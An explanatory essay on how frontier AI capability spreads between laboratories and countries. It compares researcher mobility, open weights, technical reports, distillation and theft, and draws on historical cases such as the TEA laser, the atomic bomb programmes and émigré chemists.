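# How departing AI researchers, open-weight models and differences in national law spread frontier AI capability

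## What frontier know-how is and how it crosses borders

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies, called frontier laboratories, can build one. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American. They mostly offer closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Other companies, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months.

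The reason the gap is that small is disputed. Capability leaves a laboratory when its researchers take jobs elsewhere, when someone publishes methods or weights, and when one country's law permits what another's forbids. A government that wants to regulate AI, or to keep a national lead in it, needs to know which of these routes spreads the most capability, and that depends on what the capability consists of.

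### How a laboratory builds a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training means adjusting these numbers. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole training process for six open models built at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Closed laboratories disclose much less about how they train their models.

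The work begins with gathering web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, filtering them, and, increasingly, adding text generated by other models. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) reports that the data for a single model of 30 billion parameters went through six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages, which produced 1,053 subsets. The know-how lies in choosing what to keep and in what proportions, and intuition is a poor guide. According to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, despite their apparent quality, because their narrow academic style is unlike the varied text that models learn best from.

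Pretraining comes next. The parameters start out random. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. The K2 Team trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen material with longer documents and more reasoning and code. Pretraining uses most of the compute, the amount of computation available to a developer, which depends mainly on access to chips. A full run takes hundreds of thousands of chip-hours over months, and most projects, according to SII and Xinxu AI, have the resources for only one. Teams therefore use small trial runs to make their main choices beforehand. Knowing which small results will hold at full size is a skill in itself. Hugging Face restarted the training of one of its models after a trillion tokens, and found that promising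 results from small trials sometimes failed to carry over.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model to complete tasks. The model acts in a test environment, such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A checking program scores the outcome, and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, including ones for search and scientific reasoning, merged their parameters into one model, and used demonstrations to fix the remaining weaknesses. For this stage, a team has to know how to design tasks and scoring rules, and what to do when training goes wrong. For example, when the K2 Team applied its mathematics recipe to its smallest model, the model's outputs lost their variety, and the team fixed this by alternating mathematics with coding.

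Teams evaluate the model throughout this work, using test scores to decide whether to continue, change the data or stop. These scores can be misleading. SII and Xinxu AI explain that a team can raise a half-trained model's score by feeding it worked examples early, but the model then improves less in later stages. They therefore gave intermediate versions a short round of further training before judging them.

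Infrastructure, meaning the chips and the software that divides the work among them, supports every step. SII and Xinxu AI went through more than 130 versions of their infrastructure code. One change to that code interacted badly with the training settings and caused an anomaly in the training statistics. Separate teams handled data, infrastructure, training and evaluation, and none had enough evidence to find the cause alone.

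### What is written down and what is not

Know-how is everything a team must know to carry out these steps, written down or not. Much of it can be put into files. The K2 Team published the final weights for its six models, along with 380 intermediate versions, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. Few developers publish this much. In *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code that others need to replicate the model. Meta's Llama models and the Chinese Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models are open-weight in this sense, so their users get the finished model without most of the record of how it was made.

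Even a generous release leaves out some of what its developers learned. Hugging Face observes that published reports show what worked but skip the failed ideas and late-night debugging. People who have trained several models also have tacit knowledge, which they learned by doing or by working beside someone and which is hard to convey in documents. For example, an engineer may recognise from experience which sudden jumps in the error curve are harmless and which are signs of a bug. Hugging Face calls training a learning-by-doing discipline and therefore advises teams to build a new model every two or three months.

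Training runs by SII and Xinxu AI give a rough idea of how much such learning helps. Their newly formed team made two pilot runs before its main one. After a trillion training tokens in each run, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. Both the data and the training recipe changed between runs, so nobody can attribute the gains to particular lessons. But a team that already knew the lessons could presumably have scored close to 56.8 in its first run.

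The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 was plainly a small part of what its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, spent. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that DeepSeek put the compute for that run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts they cite estimate the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware serves many purposes, so the ratio between the two figures does not measure the price of know-how.

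Tacit knowledge is different from secret knowledge, though the two are easily confused. Some of the most valuable secrets are short. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A competent listener can learn such an idea just by hearing it, but the judgement needed to debug a training run is harder to pass on, even when everyone involved is willing to share it.

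People disagree about how much the laboratories know that others do not. The essay *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that they have little "secret sauce", because open-weight models stay fairly close behind the laboratories' models despite less compute and worse data. But the gap would also be small if the laboratories had important secrets that leaked quickly, through departing employees or by some other route.

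Some tacit knowledge is also being written down. SII and Xinxu AI kept a shared record of what the team had tried, what had failed and why, which AI agents helped to write and search. The agents also turned some choices that engineers used to make by feel, such as which websites to collect text from, into procedures with a measurable result. A laboratory that works like this loses less know-how when an employee leaves, but it also has more on file for an employee or an intruder to copy.

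### The channels

Capability can cross the border of a company, a country, or both through five main channels. A researcher who moves between two laboratories in San Francisco crosses only a company's border, while a weight file on a public website is available almost everywhere at once.

| Channel | What it transfers |
|---|---|
| People who change employers | Tacit knowledge, and whatever methods and failures they remember |
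| Publication of papers and code | Methods in written form, mostly the ones that worked |
| Open weights | A finished model to run, modify and study |
| Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | Some of the other model's abilities, without its weights or the methods behind it |
| Theft | Weights, code or documents that the developer meant to keep |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who steals a frontier model's weights can use that model immediately, while someone who obtains the methods can build further models. But methods are of little use to a recipient without the compute, data and engineers to apply them.

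Written material can also pass on the results of other people's tacit knowledge. The Chinese company Moonshot AI started its Kimi K2 model from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face explains that a developer who starts from an existing architecture benefits from years of debugging without having to repeat it.

Followers also make discoveries of their own. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies, but that several other factors, lawful and unlawful, are at least as important. She listed cyber intrusion and insider threats among the risks to American companies, but warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, since Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative. This makes transfers harder to trace, because when a method turns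 up at a second company, the people there may have learned it from the first or worked it out themselves.

People disagree about what matters most in the spread of frontier capability. Some think it moves with people, because the decisive part of know-how is tacit. Others think a competent team can catch up using open weights, papers and model outputs, without hiring anyone from a frontier laboratory. A third group thinks compute matters most, because know-how spreads in any case and access to chips determines who can use it.

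### Measuring the lag

All three views make claims about how quickly followers catch up, and testing them requires a measure. The usual one is lag: the time between the date a leading model first reached a score and the date a follower reached the same score. Let L(u) be the highest score that any leader had reached by date u. For a follower that scores s on date t,

lag = t − min{u : L(u) ≥ s},

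which is t minus the earliest date on which a leader scored s or more.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines the results of several evaluations into one score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a snapshot of the index from 17 June 2026 to calculate how far each record-setting open-weight model lagged behind closed models. The best open model at that point was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 51. The first closed model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The research group Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.4 to 5 March and that of GLM-5.2 to 16 June, which gives a lag of 103 days, or 3.4 months.

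By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was already at 60, nine points above GLM-5.2. The 3.4-month figure measures how long after the leading models GLM-5.2 reached the same score. It doesn't measure the nine-point gap or predict when GLM-5.2's developer or anyone else will reach 60.

Later data show how much the two quantities can differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index from the same firm, designed for comparisons over time. On that index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, scored above Claude Fable 5. Open-weight models therefore took at most 148 days to pass the leader's June level, and possibly fewer if another open model got there earlier. By then, the leading models had improved again. A model's lag also grows if the model stays the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day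 of its release and 93 days behind on 3 December.

The measured lag also depends on the index. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 on it, and the first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. By this measure, the same model on the same day was 210 days behind, about twice as long. Raw scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. After Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in the autumn, Tom's Hardware reported a score of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, although the older and weaker GLM-5.2 had scored 51 in June.

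These figures cover only released models. The models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude are used internally for months before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) therefore warn that their estimate for Epoch AI probably understates the gap whenever closed laboratories are holding back stronger models. A measure of know-how should compare the dates on which each developer first had a working model. Suppose OpenAI had GPT-5.4 three months before releasing it and Z.ai had GLM-5.2 one month before. The 3.4-month lag between their releases would then correspond to a lag of 3.4 + 3 − 1 = 5.4 months in the ability to build such a model. The published lag is too short if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does, and too long in the opposite case.

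## The view that capability moves with people

One explanation for the short lag is that followers hire people who helped build the leading models. Weights, papers and chips matter too, but a team with all three must still learn to use them, and it learns fastest from someone who has already done the work.

The idea that capability moves with people is much older than frontier AI. In *The TEA Set*, a study of how physicists learned to build a new laser, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) wrote that "all types of knowledge, however pure, consist, in part, of tacit rules". Recent writers on the AI job market take a similar position. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) describes AI expertise as "deeply embedded in human capital". Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* that AI capabilities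 "travel with workers across organizational boundaries".

Some employers act as if capability moves with people. Wang and colleagues note that in 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million each. These offers are weak evidence for the view, though, because a company might make them to gain exceptional ability, regardless of what the person learned at a previous employer, or to keep that person away from a rival.

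A better argument is that an experienced colleague can respond to the problem in front of the team, while the writer of a document has to guess what readers will need. One physicist Collins interviewed had visited another laboratory and seen that its laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. Only previous experience enabled him to notice this. He could hardly have put it in an article beforehand, because he didn't yet know that it mattered.

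If this view is right, a trailing developer that hires from a frontier laboratory should catch up sooner than one that doesn't, given equal chips, data and access to published work.

### What a researcher carries

A researcher who leaves a frontier laboratory without taking any files still knows which approaches failed there. Published reports mostly omit these failures, so an outsider who has read every report may spend a month on an idea that the laboratory gave up a year ago. The researcher can prevent that with one sentence, but her advice may also mislead, because a method that failed with one laboratory's data or chips may work with another's.

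An experienced researcher can help when a training run becomes unstable. When the error jumps, the team has to decide whether to wait, return to an earlier saved version, remove some data or change the settings. Meanwhile, thousands of chips are idle or training a model that may be ruined. Each suspected cause needs its own experiment, and someone who has seen several such jumps will test the more likely causes first.

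Recipes for data and rewards are closer to ordinary secrets. A team may need dozens of trial runs to find a good mixture of training data, or a scoring rule that doesn't let the model earn points without doing the task, but a person can remember the result as a few numbers or sentences.

A departing researcher also knows roughly what result to expect from a model of a given size. Without that knowledge, a team can't easily tell whether a disappointing score comes from a bug or from the limits of its method. The team may give up on a good method or spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

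The ability to run a large team is probably the hardest of these to take elsewhere, because much of it depends on colleagues who stayed behind. It includes knowing when to stop accepting changes before the main training run, how to divide people between data, infrastructure and evaluation, and whose results to trust. Mistakes in these decisions can waste an entire run.

A small example, with invented numbers, shows how memory saves experiments. A team has ten candidate methods for some step in training. Exactly one works, and each test takes two weeks. If the team tries the methods one at a time in random order, it needs on average

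(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 tests,

or 11 weeks. A new colleague who remembers the right method cuts this to a single confirming test, which saves nine weeks. If she remembers only four of the methods that fail, six remain, the average falls to 3.5 tests, and she saves four weeks.

A hire saves much more when choices depend on each other. If two steps have ten options each and only one pair works together, there are 100 combinations and the average search takes 50.5 tests. But a team with enough chips could test all ten methods in the first example at once and finish in two weeks without hiring anyone, using only nine more test runs' worth of compute. A hire therefore saves the most time for a team that is short of chips.

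### Lasers that would not work

In the summer of 1971, Collins looked for every British laboratory that had built or was building a TEA laser, a type of high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. He found seven by asking at each one for the names of others. To check that he had missed none, he sent a questionnaire to every British physics department, went through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. He interviewed scientists at all seven laboratories, and later at the five in North America that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

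The laser suited his purpose well. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. There was also little doubt about whether a laboratory had learned the technique, because its laser either worked or didn't.

Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the transfer of staff. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he later explained one common failure. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long. The wire's inductance (its resistance to rapid changes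 in current) was then too high for the laser to fire. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Personal contact could also have spared laboratories unnecessary precision. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very exact machining, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that the lack of collaboration wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

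This is good evidence that contact mattered, but contact doesn't require hiring. Only four of the twelve links through which the technique spread involved a long-term move by a person, and the rest were visits and calls. If AI know-how spreads in the same way, conversations between friends at different companies may spread much of it, and counts of job changes will miss them.

Some of the failures had more to do with secrecy than with tacit knowledge. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. A fuller article could have solved that part of the problem, and somebody eventually wrote one with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and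 changed the material of its electrodes after the call.

Not every team needed help, because groups that are already skilled can reach much the same point independently. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more complex version of the laser, although the idea for the simpler one seems not to have occurred to them. But in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), Collins reports that Western scientists took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

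### Copying the atomic bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi looked for tacit knowledge in a far larger undertaking, the design of nuclear weapons. Their study, a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the history of the first bomb, interviews with nearly fifty current or former members of American weapons laboratories, and the record of how other countries built their own bombs.

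When the United States set up its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1943, most of the physics was already known. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a friend that building a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was engineering. The staff had to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, make the detonators fire together, and find out how to shape plutonium.

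Forty years later, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but still told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they relied on judgement. They said a new designer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and found that he couldn't. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and they had a motive to stress the limits of written knowledge because those limits were an argument against a ban. But MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

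The spread of the bomb offers a rough test of what people and documents each contribute. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Programme | Had people from an earlier successful design team | Tried to copy an earlier design | Start to first explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | 1942–1945 (3 years) |
| Soviet Union | No | Yes | 1945–1949 (4 years) |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | 1947–1952 (5 years) |
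| France | No | No | 1955–1960 (5 years) |
| China | No | No | about 1955–1964 (9 years) |

Britain's atomic bomb programme is evidence against the view that capability moves mainly with people. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, and after the war they helped to write a working manual from memory. Yet Britain took longer to build an atomic bomb than the Soviet Union, which had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs but nobody who had worked on the American bomb. Britain took as long as France, which had neither a design to copy nor people from an earlier design team.

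This doesn't show that the veterans were useless. Stalin gave the Soviet project the highest priority, while the British one had fewer resources and struggled to get skilled staff released from other parts of government. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can say how long design alone would have taken. The veterans' knowledge also had gaps. They could list the bomb's components clearly, but none knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode.

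The record does support the weaker claim that neither a stolen design nor about twenty veterans allowed a country to skip the work. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design, said that his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments despite the information from Fuchs. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), note that Iraq bought key equipment but still needed time to learn to operate it.

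Some evidence weighs against this view. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the "Nth Country Experiment", in which the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, at least on paper. This is consistent with the difficulties at Los Alamos, which lay mostly in making things, but it suggests that a few capable newcomers with a library can make a lot of progress on work that consists mainly of design and calculation.

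MacKenzie and Spinardi make two further concessions that matter for AI. People in later programmes learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, and they can acquire relevant tacit knowledge in neighbouring fields, such as civilian nuclear power. Similarly, an AI company learns from a rival's release that a certain level of capability is achievable, and its engineers can gain much of their experience by training smaller models.

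### What earlier migrations did

Economists have tried to measure what happens when many scientists move at once. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) studies chemists who fled to the United States from Nazi Germany and Austria. It covers all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The Nazi government dismissed 93 of them, mostly Jews, and 26 of those dismissed later worked in the United States.

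The method was to compare fields of invention. Of 166 categories of US patent in which German or Austrian academic chemists were active, 60 included at least one patent by an émigré and 106 did not. The authors then estimated

effect = (change in patenting in émigré fields) − (change in patenting in the other fields),

counting only patents by US inventors and comparing the years before and after 1933. The second term removes whatever was happening to chemistry in general. By this measure, the émigrés' arrival raised patenting in their fields by 31%.

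The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, using the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 to predict where émigrés would be active. The chemists had chosen those fields before they had any reason to consider American prospects. This estimate gave a larger increase of 71%. Moser and colleagues attribute the difference to antisemitism, which kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields in America, and to Britain taking in many of the most prominent scientists.

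Both numbers have caveats. The estimate falls most when adjusted for each field's trend before 1933. The 26 professors probably didn't produce the whole increase, because younger German chemists who had not yet become professors also moved to America and worked in the same fields.

The émigré chemists seem to have had their largest effect as teachers and collaborators. The increase in patenting came from people who were new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 categories. Americans who already worked in those fields did not become more productive. The increase was also slow. The émigrés' own applications for US patents picked up around 1937, and their American co-inventors became active in these fields mainly after 1940, seven years after the first dismissals. Patenting in the émigrés' fields stayed high into the 1950s, according to *German-Jewish Émigrés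 and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

The emigration that followed the end of the Soviet Union turned out less well for researchers in the host country. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of the main study. That study, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012), compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' to those whose research did not. The first group became less productive after 1992. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper of outstanding influence. The Soviet mathematicians' own work roughly made up for the Americans' lost output.

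Moser and colleagues suggest that the newcomers and the Americans competed for journal space and other resources that were fixed in the short run. If so, the two studies are compatible, because chemistry had room for new people while mathematics had a limited number of jobs and pages. A frontier laboratory with a fixed number of chips may be more like the mathematics departments, since every experiment a new hire runs displaces someone else's.

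Productivity is an indirect measure of whether knowledge moved. Ina Ganguli's *Immigration and Ideas* (2015) measured the movement of knowledge more directly, by tracking American citations to papers that Russian scientists had published in Soviet times. After a scientist moved to the United States, citations to his or her old papers rose compared with those to similar papers by others. The rise was largest for influential papers and for papers that Americans could already have read. This is some of the best evidence for the view that capability moves with people, because the papers were already available, and Americans cited them more once the scientists had arrived. However, a citation shows only that someone noticed a paper, not that they learned to do what its author could do.

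People can also pass knowledge to a country without moving there. In *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion* (2008), William Kerr used the surnames on US patents to estimate inventors' ethnic origins. He found that knowledge spread disproportionately between inventors of the same ethnicity in different countries. A country's manufacturing output rose by about 0.1% to 0.3% for each 1% increase in the strength of its scientific community in the United States. On this evidence, a Chinese researcher who stays in California may still speed up work in China.

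### Engineers who changed chip makers

Chip manufacturing may be a closer precedent for frontier AI. It has a few leading companies, technology that advances quickly, and much unpublished know-how. The best-known person to move between chip makers is Liang Mong-song, a senior research director who left Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chip maker, in 2009 and joined Samsung in South Korea in 2011. In early 2015 Samsung began mass production of 14-nanometre chips, slightly ahead of TSMC's comparable process. Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip maker, in late 2017. Two years later SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips too.

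The timing fits the view that he carried something important, and the delays of about four years and two years are shorter than the chemists'. But Samsung was already among the largest investors in chip research. SMIC had been working on the same generation before he came, and it reached that generation more than four years after Samsung, when the necessary machines and suppliers' knowledge were more widely available. We can't tell from his career how far either company would have got without him.

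### AI workers who change employers

For AI workers in general, there are now large samples. Wang and colleagues used about 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023, collected by the data company Revelio Labs. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI-related terms and found about 1.2 million AI workers. For each of 3,502 listed companies, they then calculated how much AI work went on at the places from which it hired:

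For each source of a company's AI hires, the share of all workers at that source who are AI workers is multiplied by the share of the company's AI hires that came from that source. The company's AI pool is the sum of these products.

For example, if a company hires three AI workers from a firm where 10% of staff work on AI, and one from a firm where 2% do, its AI pool is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%.

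Companies with a larger pool had higher sales than others in the same industry with similar capital, materials and staff. The effect is small, with an estimated coefficient of about 0.005, so doubling the pool goes with roughly 0.35% more sales. Earlier studies found a coefficient several times as large for hires of information technology (IT) workers. In one of them, Tambe and Hitt estimated that companies hiring from IT-intensive firms gained the equivalent of 20% to 30% of those firms' own returns on IT. But AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce, against about 2% for IT workers. Allowing for this, Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI effect is two to three times as large as the IT effect.

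They also argue that the benefit comes mainly from hiring people out of "flat and lean" companies, meaning those with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments. Once they include measures of these traits, the general effect of AI hiring is no longer statistically significant. The finding about flatness is hard to interpret, because they measure flatness as headcount divided by the number of management levels, which can be at most 12. A company with 96,000 employees and 12 levels scores 8,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and three levels scores 20. The measure therefore rises steeply with size, and the result may partly mean that hiring from large companies helps.

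A further worry is that well-run companies may both sell more and attract people from AI-intensive firms. Wang and colleagues tried to address this by using factors that influence hiring but should not directly affect sales, such as how strictly different states enforce non-compete clauses. The effects stayed positive and grew larger, but the authors rely only on their direction.

Li and colleagues asked whether a company's position in the network of job moves matters. They used about 535 million records and studied the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. Their main measure, PageRank, gives a company a high score if it receives AI workers from companies that themselves score highly. A rise of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a 2.3% higher company value the next year, after controlling for the number of AI workers and other characteristics. Companies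 whose position rose sharply gained about 10% in value compared with similar companies whose position did not. The evidence for a link with earnings was weaker.

Investors may be valuing the knowledge that new employees bring. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good prospects may instead attract both investors and AI workers, and that their financial data don't directly measure the transfer of knowledge.

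Their figures on who hires whom bear more directly on how capability spreads. The top tenth of companies received 55.8% of AI workers who changed jobs in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. But only 72.6% of the American companies at the centre of the AI network stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for other kinds of work, so new companies were still able to join the leading group.

Neither study provides much evidence about frontier laboratories. Both measure gains only for listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic in those years. Li and colleagues leave out China and all moves between their three regions, and their data mostly come from before generative AI was in wide use. Both studies would count someone who improved product recommendations for a retailer as an AI worker. The studies make it more plausible that AI workers carry useful knowledge to new employers,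 but they do not show that these workers carry the ability to build a leading model.

### How far the older cases apply to AI

Developers document AI methods much better than anyone documented the TEA laser. They can also copy code exactly, including details that nobody realised were important. A laser built from a diagram could fail because a wire was too long. A copied training program includes all its settings, so it should behave in much the same way on similar chips. I think this is a serious difference, and it probably makes tacit knowledge less of a barrier in AI than it was in the laser laboratories.

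But it applies only to what developers release. Frontier laboratories publish far less than the K2 Team did, and their reports are more like the Canadians' first articles. For methods that only those laboratories have, people remain one of the few lawful sources. Those methods also go out of date. A data recipe a researcher remembers from January may be of little interest by December, but the ability to diagnose a failing run should last longer.

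Another difficulty is that people who change jobs are not a random sample. Employers compete for the most able researchers, who might do well anywhere, and a company that is hiring heavily is often also buying chips. The study of émigré chemists largely avoids this problem, because a government forced them out and their earlier fields are on record. There is no comparable natural experiment for frontier AI. A useful substitute would be to compare companies that hired a researcher with similar companies that the researcher turned down, but offers are rarely public.

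Many specialised teams build a frontier model, and each person sees only part of the work. Britain had more than twenty veterans of Los Alamos and still had gaps in its knowledge of the bomb. A group that leaves together, with people from data, infrastructure and training, should take much more knowledge with it than the same number of people who leave separately for different employers.

People who move also spread capability too slowly to explain the short lag between closed and open-weight models. Results came about two years after Liang's move to SMIC, about four after his move to Samsung, five after the start of the British bomb programme, and seven or more among the chemists' collaborators. In June 2026, the best open-weight model was between three and seven months behind the closed leaders, depending on the index.

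Most of the delay in the older cases came from things an AI company doesn't have to do, such as building a plutonium industry or waiting for students to grow into inventors. If the company has chips, it can test a new colleague's advice within days. But pretraining alone takes months for a large model, so a researcher who changes jobs after a leading model comes out can hardly be the reason a rival matches it three months later. To have made a difference, the researcher must have arrived before the rival fixed the design of its main training run, and probably before the leading model was public. It is worth checking those dates before crediting a follower's success to a particular hire.

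## The view that open weights, papers and model outputs carry capability on their own

Some analysts think frontier AI capability can spread without anyone changing jobs, because a file is available the day its developer publishes it. People who change jobs often arrive too late to explain why other developers lag by only a few months.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues come close to this view in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). They describe a cycle in which a frontier laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then rivals identify the main advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap. "Nothing stays secret forever", they write. In their tests, open models caught up about twice as fast in each new period, most recently in five to six months. Some American officials hold a more hostile version of this view, that Chinese developers keep up mainly by training on the outputs of American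 models.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two cases that support this view. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, some of them using several times less training compute. Knowing that it could be done probably helped them, but gossip and job moves may have helped too, so the o1 case doesn't show whether the capability spread through artefacts or through people.

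### What a weight release hands over

In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes how the company then released the weights, a technical report and some of its infrastructure tools. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for any single chip but fits on a modest cluster.

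The recipient also gets the architecture, because nobody can run a model without knowing how its layers fit together. They can train the model further, for instance on a company's own code, without paying for pretraining. This may be the most valuable part of a release, since pretraining takes most of the compute and much of the skill.

Weights don't show which web pages the developer threw away, which experiments failed, or how it wrote the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning. These are part of the pipeline that will make the next model, and the developer normally keeps most of that pipeline private.

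A company that builds on someone else's weights depends on the next release, which may not come. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models, and that Meta, once the best-known defender of open weights, has wavered.

### What others took from one technical report

Technical reports contain some of the information missing from the weights. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 is among the most detailed that any leading developer has published, and other developers have copied several of its methods.

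| Method in the report | What it does | Who used it later |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the model's stored record of earlier text, which saves memory | Moonshot AI, for Kimi K2 |
| Many small experts | Divides most layers into 256 subnetworks and uses eight of them, plus a shared one, for each token | Moonshot AI, for Kimi K2, with 384 subnetworks |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | Runs reinforcement learning without a second large model to judge each attempt | Alibaba, for Qwen3; the American non-profit Ai2, for Olmo 3 |

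DeepSeek explains these methods well enough for a competent engineer to rebuild them. With many experts, for example, some tend to get too much of the work while others sit idle. DeepSeek's solution was to give each expert an adjustable bonus and send each token to the experts with the highest

score + bonus.

After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overused experts and raises that of underused ones.

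GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in an earlier paper, is as simple. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward. The software then calculates

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one attempt in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

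DeepSeek was much less forthcoming about data. It said it used 14.8 trillion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code, but released neither the data nor a recipe for it. It also wrote that the main training run had no unrecoverable jumps in error and never had to return to an earlier version of the model. That is impressive, but readers can't learn how to achieve it from that statement.

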